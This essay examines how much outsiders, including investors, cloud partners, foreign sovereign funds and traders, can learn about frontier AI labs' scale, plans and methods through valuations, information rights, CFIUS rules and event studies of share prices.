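Anthropic was valued at $380 billion in February 2026, and on May 28 it announced a valuation of $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Judging by its public revenue figures, revenue growth is a simpler explanation for the increase than investors having seen an unreleased model far ahead of anything on the market.

| Date in 2026 | Valuation | Run-rate revenue | Valuation ÷ revenue |
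|---|---|---|---|
| February 12 | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| May 28 | $965 billion | over $47 billion | under 21 |

Revenue had more than tripled in three and a half months, while the valuation had risen about 2.5-fold, so investors were paying less for each dollar of revenue than before. The new investment itself accounted for $65 billion of the increase in valuation.

Anthropic had also made technical progress, but most of it was public. In April it had announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company gave only selected users access. When the round closed, Anthropic had just released another model, Claude Opus 4.8, and was promising to release a Mythos-class model widely within weeks, according to Fortune (2026). It had also announced large new supplies of compute from Amazon, Google and SpaceX, which mattered because a shortage had been limiting what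 it could sell.

Investors may also have seen something secret, but a competitor looking for signs of a hidden breakthrough would learn more from a rise in valuation that revenue and public news don't explain than from a rise alone. The date of the valuation also matters because investors may agree on a price weeks before the company announces it, and they may not know about products released in between.

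### Optimism and the law against fraud

Founders gain from optimism because a higher valuation lets them raise the same money by selling a smaller share of the company. Before its IPO, Anthropic was preparing to tell investors that its total addressable market was worth more than $30 trillion, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2026). A total addressable market is the yearly revenue a company would have if it captured its entire market, and $30 trillion is about a quarter of the world's economic output. Critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", making its products sound powerful by calling them dangerous, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026).

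However, most of the revenue forecasts that leaked or reached the press in 2025 and 2026 were too low. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Spent $34 Billion in 2025 Against $13 Billion in Revenue* (2026) gives OpenAI's internal target for that year, and Euronext gives Anthropic's projections for the second quarter of 2026.

| Forecast | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue in 2025 | $10 billion | $13.07 billion |
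| Anthropic's revenue in 2026 | up to $18 billion | $33.3 billion by the end of September |
| Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 | at least $10.9 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Anthropic's operating profit in that quarter | $559 million | $974 million |
| Coatue's estimate of Anthropic's run rate at the end of 2026 | $30 billion | over $47 billion by May |

Anthropic's shares opened on their first day of trading in November 2026 above the $1.995 trillion valuation that Coatue had projected for 2030, a projection that had looked ambitious in January. These examples come from an exceptional boom and two of its most successful companies, so they do not show that pitches are generally cautious. OpenAI also underestimated its costs and repeatedly had to raise its forecasts of them. Still, a competitor that dismissed every leaked number as a boast would have underestimated both labs.

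Anti-fraud law applies to private sales of shares as well as public ones. A founder who knowingly gives investors a false sales figure can be sued or prosecuted, but a forecast that turns out to be wrong is generally not fraud if the founder believed it and did not hide facts that undermined it. Since 1995, a statute has given listed companies extra protection for forecasts that come with meaningful warnings. The statute does not cover private companies or IPOs, although courts often protect forecasts with specific warnings in those cases too.

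In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York and the SEC charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, who had raised more than $40 million. They alleged that he told investors Nate's AI could complete online purchases without human help, when the automation rate was effectively zero and workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were placing the orders by hand.

Nate already had a measurable automation rate when Saniger pitched investors, so investigators could check his claims against it. In 2023, nobody could have checked Anthropic's statement that future models could begin to automate much of the economy. A lab that wants to excite investors without much legal risk therefore has reason to talk about its future models and be vague about tests of its current ones. A rival that obtains the pitch can learn how much the lab plans to spend and what it hopes to build, but may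 find little reliable evidence of what the lab's models can already do.

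## What private and foreign investors are entitled to know

In a pitch, a lab tells potential investors what it wants them to believe. Investors who buy shares may also gain legal rights to some of the information the lab's managers have. A small shareholder may have to sue to get a few documents, while a cloud company that owns part of a lab may have engineers working alongside the lab's own and a license to use its models.

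### From inspecting records to using the technology

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law sets the minimum information their shareholders are entitled to. Large investors negotiate for more. The table lists these rights from those that give investors the least information to those that give the most.

| Right | What the investor usually sees | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
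| Inspection under Delaware law | Annual accounts, board minutes and some board papers | Proper purpose, confidentiality |
| Contractual information rights | Quarterly accounts and yearly budgets | Minimum stake, confidentiality, exclusion of competitors |
| Board observer's seat | Board papers and discussions | No vote, exclusion from sensitive items |
| Board seat | Almost anything a director needs | Duties to the company, conflicts of interest |
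| Technology license | Models, code and sometimes research methods | Permitted uses, end date |

Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets any shareholder inspect a company's records for a "proper purpose", meaning one reasonably related to her interests as a shareholder. Proper purposes include valuing her shares and, if she has some evidence of mismanagement, investigating it. Holders of non-voting shares have this right too. According to its registration statement, Anthropic has a class of non-voting shares, Class N, held mainly by its business partners.

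In March 2025 Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records. The right now covers mostly formal records, such as the last three years' accounts, board minutes and papers given to directors. To get anything else, such as managers' emails, a shareholder usually must show a compelling need. A rival that bought a few shares to find out how a lab trains its models would lack the proper purpose that the law requires. A shareholder with good reason to distrust the managers might see board papers that reveal a lab's spending and direction, but the company can insist that she keep them confidential.

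Start-ups often ask employees who receive shares to waive their rights under section 220. But an SEC rule still requires a private company to give its staff financial statements and a description of the risks if it issues them more than $10 million of shares within a year. At a large lab, thousands of people could receive this information.

Investors with larger stakes rely on contracts. The National Venture Capital Association's model agreement, which many American start-ups adapt, gives "major investors" annual and quarterly accounts and a budget for the coming year. The company negotiates how many shares make an investor major. It can withhold trade secrets and deny these rights to competitors. The rights normally end when the company goes public. From then on, another SEC rule, Regulation FD, bars it from giving material information to selected shareholders unless they agree to keep it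 confidential.

The public rarely sees such contracts while a lab is private. Anthropic attached its investors' rights agreement to its registration statement in October 2026, along with financing agreements with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Competitors could then read what Anthropic had promised its investors, though Anthropic had blacked out many commercial terms.

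The usual definition of a competitor, as in the model agreement, excludes investment firms that own less than about 20% of a rival, so a fund can hold shares in several labs and receive accounts from all of them. Sequoia, for example, was already an investor in OpenAI when it helped lead Anthropic's $65 billion round. OpenAI has tried to limit this. In Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, its chief executive, Sam Altman, stated under oath that investors with continuing access to its confidential information would lose that access if they made non-passive investments in competitors. Passive stakes would not trigger the rule. Confidentiality agreements forbid a fund to pass one lab's budget to another, but its partners still know that budget when they advise the other lab on how much to spend.

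A board observer attends directors' meetings and receives their papers but cannot vote. The company can normally ask an observer to leave when the board discusses trade secrets, legal advice or a conflict of interest. Microsoft obtained an observer's seat at OpenAI after the board briefly fired Altman in November 2023, and gave it up in July 2024 under scrutiny from competition regulators. OpenAI promised to hold regular meetings to share its progress with Microsoft and its other main partners and investors.

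Directors see more than observers because they have to approve budgets and major deals. Delaware courts give them almost unrestricted access to the company's information. If an investor appointed a director, the courts generally presume that she may share what she learns with that investor, unless the company has arranged otherwise. She still owes loyalty to the whole company and cannot use its secrets to help a rival. Reid Hoffman sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years, then left OpenAI's board in March 2023 to avoid potential conflicts of interest.

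### What cloud companies learn from the labs they finance

Engineers at a lab's cloud supplier sometimes know how a training method works, which even a director of the lab may not know. The largest suppliers are also shareholders. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about their partnerships, and the companies provided information through September. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), which presents the FTC staff's findings, is the best public evidence of what supplier-investors learn. Because the FTC removed most of the names to protect trade secrets, readers usually cannot tell which company a finding concerns.

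The findings cover all four things that a lab may want to hide.

| What a lab may hide | What at least one cloud company received or expected |
|---|---|
| Scale | Forecasts of the lab's computing needs, and regular financial data |
| Direction | Advance notice of important decisions, and a say in some of them |
| Capability | New models no later than the lab's own customers got them |
| Method | Model specifications, development methods and working contact with researchers |

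Investors learn some of what they know about a lab by supplying its compute. A cloud company has to know how many chips a lab will need, and where, long before it can install them. One cloud company described its partnership as a crystal ball that showed the infrastructure AI would need for years ahead. It expected to use this to design chips, networks and data centers that would beat its competitors'.

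Cloud companies also had information unrelated to running data centers. One could see how many customers its partner lab served directly, and it followed weekly revenue trends. At least one contract required the lab to share financial and performance data. One partnership effectively barred the lab from releasing a model on its own before the cloud company could offer it. The cloud company would need to prepare for a launch, so it would probably know about an important model before the public did.

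The most striking documents concern the sharing of technical information. At least one partnership let the two companies exchange employees, who could spend most of their time working with the other company. One respondent called these employees "the primary vehicle" for transferring information about technology. Early in another partnership, the cloud company listed insights into pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, among the things the partners might share. At least one cloud company also had access to the text its partner's models produced and planned to train its own models on it.

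The cloud companies wanted this information partly because they were building models themselves. One viewed its partnership as a "bridge" until its own models could compete. Another wrote that working with a lab would teach it the "art" of refining models sooner than if it waited for its own models to mature. One respondent's internal document mentioned the risk that cloud companies would end up "cloning" their partners' research.

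These documents show what the companies could learn and hoped to learn, but they don't prove that anyone copied a method. The FTC staff studied three partnerships and stressed that their study was not a formal legal or economic analysis. The labs also gained from the exchange. Their partners' engineers helped them fix failures, and Anthropic has worked closely with Amazon on Amazon's Trainium chips.

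This conflict is one reason Anthropic plans to lease its own data centers. In its registration statement, quoted by Forlini, it warned that its cloud suppliers may "gain insight" into its business as well as its computing needs. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also buy its models. A customer learns what a model can do on real work, a supplier learns how much compute it takes, and a shareholder may see whether it makes money, but few outsiders learn even two of these things.

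Limits on ownership do little to restrict what investors can learn. Rijo found that Amazon's stake in Anthropic may not exceed 12%. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, and some of Amazon's money depends on how much computing capacity comes into use, so both must be able to find out whether Anthropic has met its targets. Other shareholders cannot, because Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets, capacity amounts and chip prices. SEC rules allow this if the information is confidential and not material. Anthropic would still need to tell Amazon about its capacity even if Amazon sold all its shares. Leasing its own data centers will not keep Anthropic's capacity completely secret, because whoever runs them will know their size.

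### Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology

Microsoft has the most extensive known rights of any outside investor to a frontier lab's technology. In November 2023, after OpenAI fired Sam Altman, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation".

Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their terms in October 2025. Microsoft (2025) announced that it could use OpenAI's models and products through 2032. It also had a right to OpenAI's research, which the companies defined as the confidential methods used to develop models and systems. That right was to last through 2030 or until an independent panel confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), whichever came first. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

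The definition of research included models that OpenAI built only for internal use, so Microsoft would have had rights to a powerful model even if OpenAI never released it. The definition excluded model architecture, weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the code for running and fine-tuning models, but Microsoft kept its rights to all of these. Once the research right ended, Microsoft would still have what it needed to run OpenAI's models, but not the new methods for building the next ones.

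A license to use a method is different from a right to have someone explain it. Much of what researchers know about training never gets written down, which may be why companies exchanged employees, as the FTC found. The October announcement does not show how much of OpenAI's research Microsoft receives, or how quickly.

Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other companies. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone had declared AGI, its models would be subject to compute thresholds well above the size of the systems used to train the leading models of the time. These thresholds are presumably upper limits that let Microsoft use OpenAI's technology to build a competitor to OpenAI's current products, while protecting OpenAI's lead at much larger scales.

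OpenAI (2026) wrote that under the latest announced amendment, dated April 27, 2026, Microsoft would keep its license to models and products through 2032, but the license would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI may now sell its products on any cloud, though they normally still ship first on Microsoft's. OpenAI did not mention the research right. Microsoft probably still has it, because an amendment usually leaves other terms in place, but a short public summary could easily omit a change. It is also unclear whether an expert panel still has a role. The revenue OpenAI shares with Microsoft used to depend on the panel's verdict but no longer depends on technical progress.

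Sweezy (2026) reported in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* that by June, Microsoft had its own frontier models and was competing directly with OpenAI. A standard competitor clause would cut off a venture fund in this position. But Microsoft had paid for its rights years earlier, when OpenAI needed its money and data centers, and OpenAI could remove those rights only by negotiation.

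The license also creates another target for espionage, because a spy who wants OpenAI's methods can look for them at Microsoft, where OpenAI does not control the security.

### When the US government can review a foreign stake

Microsoft is American, so its access raises questions about competition more than about national security. When an investor is foreign, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) may review the investment. The Treasury leads this group of federal agencies, which President Gerald Ford created in 1975 amid concern about investment by oil-exporting countries. CFIUS can clear an investment, impose conditions or recommend that the president block it.

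Until 2018 CFIUS could review only investments that gave a foreigner control of an American business. Congress then extended its powers to some minority stakes in companies that work with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* put the change into effect in 2020. Under these rules, CFIUS can review even a very small stake in such a company if it gives the investor any of the following:

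- a seat on the board, an observer's seat or the right to nominate a director
- involvement in important decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data, other than by voting shares
- access to "material nonpublic technical information"

The definition of "material nonpublic technical information" determines how much a passive investor can learn. CustomsMobile's *Material nonpublic technical information* (2018) reproduces the definition from the pilot program that preceded the current rules. That definition covers nonpublic information, including methods, that is "necessary to design, fabricate, develop, test, produce, or manufacture critical technologies". It excludes financial information about a company's performance. The current definition, in section 800.232 of the Treasury's regulations, keeps both parts and also covers some information about critical infrastructure.

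In one example from the regulations, which fits an AI lab quite well, a company developing a critical technology agrees to notify a foreign fund when it completes a demonstration prototype. The notice will identify the milestone but give no technical details. According to FindLaw's *Material nonpublic technical information*, which reproduces the example, this does not count as access to technical information.

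A foreign fund could therefore receive a lab's revenue and compute bill every quarter without triggering a review of its stake. The financial exclusion may not cover a budget for the next training run, which describes a plan rather than past performance, but the budget probably falls outside the definition anyway because nobody needs it to build the model. By analogy with the prototype, the lab could also tell the fund that a new model had passed an internal test, as long as it did not explain how. The rules therefore restrict information about a lab's methods far more than information about its scale or plans.

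Training code and model weights come much closer to meeting the definition, but only if the lab's models count as a critical technology. Critical technologies are mostly those under US export controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration placed export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply. Whether CFIUS has jurisdiction over a minority stake can therefore depend on an export rule that changes between administrations, though a lab may still qualify because of other controlled technology or the personal data it holds.

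CFIUS can also review a foreign investment without blocking it. Most filings are voluntary, though the committee can investigate investments that nobody reported. Filing is mandatory for some investments in critical technologies and for any deal in which a company at least 49% held by a foreign government acquires at least 25% of the votes in a sensitive business. A quarter of Anthropic was worth $95 billion at its February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, and state funds buy far smaller stakes in frontier labs.

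### Gulf sovereign funds

Anthropic gained a large Gulf shareholder that it had not chosen. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had bought about 8% of Anthropic before going bankrupt in 2022. When FTX's bankruptcy administrators sold most of these shares in 2024, the largest buyer, at about $500 million, was a company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund. The shares carried no voting rights. According to CNBC, Anthropic had ruled out Saudi money for national security reasons.

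In a message to employees that Wired published in July 2025, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He wanted purely financial investment, without other concessions, but acknowledged that the prospect of money in later rounds could give such investors some soft power over the company. In February 2026, MGX, an Abu Dhabi AI fund that had already invested in OpenAI and xAI, helped lead Anthropic's $30 billion round, and the Qatar Investment Authority took part.

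If the funds accepted the terms Amodei wanted, CFIUS had no grounds to review their stakes. They could still have received Anthropic's accounts, including its compute bill, before these were public. An investor with accounts from three labs could compare how much each earned per dollar spent on compute. Now that Anthropic and SpaceX publish quarterly reports, private accounts give a fund the greatest advantage over the public at OpenAI.

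Unlike a typical passive fund, MGX is chaired by the UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who also chairs G42, the country's leading AI company. G42 helped found MGX and has engineers who could use technical information. It is also building a large data center in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI will use, so it could learn about OpenAI's hardware as a supplier whether or not MGX owned any shares.

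Some Gulf money has gone to Chinese labs as well. In 2024 Prosperity7, the venture arm of Saudi Arabia's state oil company, invested in Zhipu, the lab now called Z.ai. A state that invests in both American and Chinese labs could learn how they compare, and neither country's government would want it to share that with the other. Nothing suggests that Prosperity7 passed information between the countries.

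### Owners hidden behind pooled vehicles

A lab can enforce a competitor clause, and CFIUS can screen a foreign investor, only if they know who the investor is. Many people buy into private labs through a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company or partnership that pools their money to buy shares in one business. The lab's shareholder register lists the SPV, not the people behind it. One SPV can also own part of another, so the SPV manager who deals with the lab may not know the final owners either.

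SpaceX discovered one such investor through a stock exchange filing. In 2021 Leo Group, a Chinese company, put $50 million into an American fund that was buying SpaceX shares. Leo Group is listed in Shenzhen and announced the investment to its shareholders. SpaceX objected when it found out, and the fund's manager removed Leo Group from the deal. Leo Group then sued the manager in Delaware. ProPublica reported in 2025 that, according to testimony in the case, SpaceX had accepted Chinese investors if their money came through the Cayman Islands or other offshore centers. An unlisted Chinese buyer would have had no reason to announce the purchase, so SpaceX might never have found out.

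An owner at the end of such a chain usually learns little. She owns part of the SPV, not of the lab, so she cannot use section 220 to inspect the lab's records. Any accounts the lab sends go to the manager. Many SPV investors know only the share price and what they read in the press. The danger is greater when the manager has a direct relationship with the lab and is willing to pass on what he hears.

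Under US rules, a foreigner's stake in a fund does not normally bring the fund's investments under CFIUS review if an American manager makes the decisions and the foreigner has no control over the fund and no access to technical information. A dishonest manager could falsely claim to meet these conditions, and CFIUS would have to discover the violation by other means.

The labs have tried to shut out SPVs. In August 2025 OpenAI warned that it might not recognize shares sold without its consent, including through SPVs. A lab can fairly easily block an unauthorized transfer of its own shares, but it has much less power to stop someone from selling part of a fund that already owns them. Listing makes it harder still to control who invests, since anyone with a brokerage account can now buy Anthropic shares. US law requires an investor to disclose a stake of more than 5% in a listed company's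 voting shares. At Anthropic's IPO valuation, 5% of the whole company was worth about $75 billion, so a foreign government could own a large stake without reporting it. However, it would be entitled only to the information that every public shareholder gets.

### Limits on American money in Chinese labs

The United States also restricts investment in the other direction. Since January 2025, a Treasury rule has barred Americans from many private investments in Chinese companies that develop advanced AI, including models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, the amount Anthropic planned to use for the model in its 2023 pitch. The Treasury reasons that private investors provide money but also help companies recruit staff, find customers and manage growth. The rule therefore makes an exception for listed shares that carry only ordinary shareholder rights. An American can buy MiniMax shares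 on the Hong Kong exchange and learn about the company's spending from its public accounts, even though a private investment in the company might be illegal.

Since 2021 China has required a security review before a foreign investor gains control of a company in important information technology, and it counts significant influence over decisions as control. It also restricts foreign ownership of many internet services, which is why some Chinese companies raise foreign money through offshore holding companies. In January 2026 the Commerce Ministry announced that it would examine whether Meta's purchase of the AI company Manus complied with export controls and other laws. China thus treated the sale as a possible transfer of technology, even though Manus's Chinese founders had already moved the company to Singapore.

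Together these rules reduce what each side can learn through ownership. An American fund that cannot invest privately in a Chinese lab will not receive the lab's accounts or sit on its board, and the US government loses a possible source of information about a competitor.

### Evidence that investment moves knowledge

Screening makes sense only if foreign investors take knowledge home. *Fencing off Silicon Valley* (Akcigit, Ates and colleagues, 2020) tests this for corporate venture capital, which is investment in start-ups by established companies. It starts with a mathematical model of two countries whose companies compete to become more productive. In the model, a start-up with better technology may be unable to raise money at home, but a foreign company can provide the money and learn from the start-up. This benefits the start-up but may create a security threat that the start-up's government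 has to pay to counter.

In the model, foreign companies invest most when they are far behind, because they have the most to learn. As they catch up, their chance of investing falls toward zero. The government can deter them by raising the cost of foreign investment, but some good start-ups will then get no money. With realistic values for the economy, the best policy is to lower the barriers to foreign investment. Raising them makes sense only if the cost of military competition is very large.

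The economists then collected data on investments in American start-ups by 344 companies from 32 countries between 1976 and 2015, and used patents to trace the knowledge. If a Japanese company invested in an American chip start-up, for example, they checked whether Japanese inventors began to patent more in the start-up's fields and to cite more patents in those fields. They also checked whether the investor itself cited the start-up more often.

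All of these measures rose around the time of the investment or after it. The effects were stronger in more basic technologies, which are probably harder to learn from outside. Companies also invested more often in fields where their country was further behind the United States, as the model predicts. For Chinese investors, the estimated flow of knowledge was two to three times as large as for the whole sample.

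Akcigit and colleagues call the results suggestive, because they could not find investments that happened for reasons unrelated to the technology. A foreign company may invest in a field because its country is already about to expand there, so patents would rise even if the company learned nothing from the start-up. And because patents are public, an investor that cites a start-up's patents more often has been paying attention to it but may not have learned any secrets. AI labs keep many of their best methods secret instead of patenting them, so a similar study of OpenAI or Anthropic could miss the most valuable transfers.

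Individual cases show how knowledge may have moved. Skyline Software Systems, a Virginia company with US Army funding, makes software that builds realistic 3D landscapes for uses such as planning military missions. In 2013 it took money from a Chinese company, which now displays Skyline's technology on its website under a heading about military and national defense. But the study also found benefits for the United States. More foreign investment in a field was followed by more patents from American start-ups there. Some founders turned to Chinese companies because American investors had lost interest.

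The results may not apply to sovereign funds, which the study did not cover. A chip company that invests in a chip start-up has engineers who can use what they learn, and it may send an observer to board meetings. A sovereign fund typically owns small stakes in hundreds of businesses and employs financial analysts. Its managers are accountable for their returns, and a fund caught passing on secrets would struggle to get into the next deal. Financial motives are enough to explain the Gulf funds' purchases. Anthropic's valuation almost quadrupled between February 2026 and its IPO in November, even if new money accounts for part of the rise.

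This argument is strong for a fund that receives only financial accounts and has no ties to an AI company. It is weaker for MGX, which has links to G42, and because Abu Dhabi is far enough behind the leading labs to have much to learn. Even so, MGX would probably learn more about methods from G42's engineers working with OpenAI than from any document OpenAI sends its shareholders.

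## Secrets inferred from share prices

Investors with information rights usually have to promise confidentiality, but trading can also reveal secrets. Someone who knows that a company is about to win a large order can profit by buying its shares, and her purchases push up the price. Purchases by people who have only guessed correctly have the same effect. An outsider who sees the price rise without any public explanation may be able to work out why.

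### Measuring an abnormal return

Most changes in share prices have nothing to do with secrets. To filter out movements of the whole market, economists use an event study, a statistical test of whether a share price moved abnormally around a date or event. They first look at several months of ordinary trading to estimate how the share usually moves with the market, then compare this with what happened:

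expected return = α + (β × market return)

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

Here β measures how strongly the share follows the market, and α is its average return when the market doesn't move. Suppose a chip supplier has a β of 1.5 and an α of zero. If the market falls 2% and the supplier's shares fall 1%, the abnormal return is

−1% − (1.5 × −2%) = +2%

The shares fell by less than expected, so some investors may have had good news about the supplier. Adding up the abnormal returns over several days gives the cumulative abnormal return, which also captures news that spreads slowly. Abnormal returns are informative only when compared with the share's usual ups and downs. If this supplier's abnormal return is often 2% in either direction, another 2% day isn't evidence that investors knew a secret.

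### Alchian and the hydrogen bomb

In the early 1950s the economist Armen Alchian worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. He and his colleagues knew that the United States was developing a hydrogen bomb, but the engineers would not tell them what fuel it used. Alchian looked up the producers of the likely materials, including lithium, beryllium, thorium and thallium, in a government yearbook and asked a stockbroker for their share prices. Only shares in the Lithium Corporation of America had risen sharply, and lithium was the right answer. He circulated a memorandum called "The Stock Market Speaks", which RAND soon told him to withdraw.

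The memorandum is lost. Newhard (2014), in *The stock market speaks*, writes that RAND confiscated and destroyed it, though Alchian recalled only putting it away. Newhard reconstructed the study from two of Alchian's recollections, which conflict with each other and with the prices in old newspapers.

| | Alchian's interview of 2000 | Alchian's later published account | Prices found by Newhard |
|---|---|---|---|
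| Price before the rise | $2 | $2–3 in August | $3.50 in mid-September 1953, the year's low |
| Price after the rise | about $10, around October | about $13 in December | $5.125 on December 31, 1953; $13.125 on March 23, 1954 |

The first American test of a lithium-fueled hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, took place on March 1, 1954, local time, so the shares passed $13 three weeks after the test, not two months before it. Alchian remembered writing the memorandum in January. If he did, he had seen a much smaller rise than the one he described, because he could only have seen a price of $13 after the test.

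For his replication, Newhard used the same kind of yearbook to list the producers of each material and collected their daily share prices for 1953 and 1954 from The Wall Street Journal. He left out large companies such as DuPont and Westinghouse because a new bomb fuel would hardly affect their profits. He compared the remaining four companies with the Dow Jones index.

| Company | Material | Two months before the test | March 1954 | All of 1954 |
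|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium Corporation | Lithium | +73% | +28% | +461% |
| Beryllium Corporation | Beryllium | +10% | −5% | +64% |
| American Smelting | Thallium | +2% | +15% | +61% |
| Metal Hydrides | Thorium | −12% | +20% | +62% |
| Dow Jones index | | +5% | +2% | +43% |

The 73% rise before the test is the best evidence for Alchian's story. Newhard considers it consistent with a leak of inside information. However, he compared raw returns and did not estimate each share's β or test whether chance could explain the difference. Lithium Corporation's price was also volatile, having gained 34% in November 1953 and lost 13% in December.

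The fuel was not completely secret either. In 1952 *Popular Science* speculated that hydrogen bombs might contain lithium. On January 28, 1954, a month before the test, The Wall Street Journal called lithium "the key in making a new top-secret hydrogen bomb". Demand for lithium in greases and ceramics was also growing, and Lithium Corporation's profit for the first nine months of 1953 was almost seven times that of a year earlier. Some buyers of the shares may have known about the bomb, but others could have relied on the newspaper report.

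After the test, the share price rose before the press understood what had happened. Newspapers first reported that an "atomic device" had exploded and told readers to expect a hydrogen bomb later in the month. By March 12, the shares had gained 24%, and the press was still expecting the hydrogen bomb. On March 14, The New York Times reported that the United States had already set off its most powerful hydrogen blast.

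One success, found by looking back, proves little. With four candidate materials, someone who picked a company at random would have been right one time in four. If ten analysts had each guessed at a different secret in this way, the chance that at least one was right would have been

1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 94%

People retell the story of the analyst who was right and forget the analysts who were wrong, so a fairer test would choose cases by a fixed rule and count the failures too.

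### Shares before secret coups

Dube, Kaplan and Naidu (2011) carried out such a test in *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information*. They looked for every CIA attempt to overthrow a government that had nationalized a listed company's property, provided that the planning documents were now public. Iran, Guatemala, Congo, Cuba and Chile met these conditions. The economists used the documents to date 22 secret events, mostly decisions to approve, fund or cancel an operation. If traders knew about these decisions, the companies' shares should have risen after approvals and fallen after cancellations.

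A company that had lost most of its property would gain more from a coup than one that had lost little. Dube and colleagues therefore measured each company's exposure, the value of its nationalized assets divided by its market value, and estimated this relationship:

daily return = usual response to the market + (γ × exposure) + chance

The middle term applies only in the days after a decision. The effect over *k* days is *k* × γ × exposure. For a company with an exposure of one, meaning the government had in effect taken all of it, the estimated gain was 9.4% over four days and 13.4% over sixteen. The four-day estimate had a standard error of 2.7 percentage points, so that gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

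Several checks support the result. The shares showed no trend before the decisions, so the CIA was not responding to falling prices. The effect was at least as large for operations that never took place, where a coup could not have moved the price. But there was no effect in Cuba, and the effect in Chile was too small to distinguish from zero. The news about Cuba may not have surprised traders, as President Kennedy reportedly complained that Fidel Castro didn't need spies in the United States because he could read the newspapers. Alternatively, traders may have doubted that the invasion would succeed.

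The economists could not identify the traders, but information could have leaked by many routes. Allen Dulles, who ran the CIA when four of the five operations began, had been on the board of the United Fruit Company, whose land Guatemala had nationalized.

These results do not mean that a foreign government could have discovered the coups by watching share prices. No company in the sample had lost everything, and the average exposure was only 18%. The table shows the effect on the three companies in the countries with clear results. The last column shows each share's typical variation over four days, calculated as the standard deviation of its daily returns multiplied by √4.

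| Company | Country | Gain at an exposure of one | Exposure | Gain for this company | Typical four-day variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union Minière | Congo | 22.7% | 34% | 7.7% | 5.4% |
| United Fruit | Guatemala | 16.5% | 15% | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| Anglo-Iranian Oil | Iran | 7.4% | 31% | 2.3% | 4.1% |

United Fruit's shares would have gained 2.4% or more by chance in roughly one of every seven four-day periods. Dube and colleagues could detect the leaks because they knew the dates of the decisions and could average over many of them, while an analyst in 1954 didn't know the dates or that there was anything to look for.

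### Blame for the Challenger disaster

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, and the cause was not yet public. *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market* (Maloney and Mulherin, 2003) tracked the share prices of the shuttle's four main contractors minute by minute.

The accident happened at 11:39 a.m., and the first news report reached traders at 11:47. Five minutes later, the New York Stock Exchange suspended trading in Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, because so many people wanted to sell. By the end of the day its shares had lost 11.86%, while those of Lockheed, Martin Marietta and Rockwell had lost 2–3%. On an average day in the previous three months, Morton Thiokol's shares had gained 0.21%, with a standard deviation of 1.86 percentage points. The fall was therefore

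(11.86 + 0.21) ÷ 1.86 ≈ 6.5 standard deviations

from the average, compared with less than two for each of the other companies. More than four months later, an official commission blamed seals in Morton Thiokol's boosters that had stiffened in the cold.

Morton Thiokol depended more on NASA, the US space agency, than the others, but Maloney and Mulherin calculated that this would explain a fall of only about 4.5%. The company lost about $200 million in market value that day, roughly what the accident eventually cost it in settlements, lost contracts and repair work done at no profit.

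The prices were harder to read in the first half hour. Martin Marietta fell as much as 8.5%, more than Morton Thiokol had fallen when trading in its shares resumed. Anyone judging by the noon prices could have blamed the wrong company. Maloney and Mulherin also found no evidence of who had brought the information to the market. Morton Thiokol's engineers had advised against launching in the cold that morning, so some people knew of the problem, but there is no record of company insiders selling shares that day.

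### Looking for AI's lithium company

Lithium Corporation was a useful clue because it was tiny and sold one product. Its sales were $2.3 million in 1953 and $12.2 million in 1956. The closest equivalents in AI are the listed companies that supply labs with chips and data centers, but the largest are far too big for one secret order to show in their share prices. Nvidia lost $589 billion of market value when its shares fell 17% on January 27, 2025, according to a press report cited in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren 2025), so it had been worth about $3.5 trillion. A secret order for $10 billion of chips, even if all of it were profit, would have added less than 0.3% to that.

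Orders can sharply move the shares of smaller suppliers. On October 6, 2025, AMD announced that it would supply OpenAI, and its shares were up 28% by midday (Goldman, 2025, *AMD stock jumps on OpenAI deal*). A week later, Broadcom's shares rose 10% in one session after it announced its own OpenAI agreement (Bloomberg, 2025, *OpenAI's Deals With Broadcom, AMD Show How Big AI Market Can Be*). But these gains came after the announcements. AMD's 28% jump means most investors had not known about the order or had not guessed its size, so a competitor who watched the shares in September would probably have missed it.

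Suppliers also serve many labs, so an unexplained rise in Broadcom's shares could reflect an order from Google, Anthropic or OpenAI. The company's later filings may not name the customer. False alarms would be common too. If an analyst followed 50 suppliers and investigated every abnormal return of more than two standard deviations, she would have more than two cases a day by chance alone.

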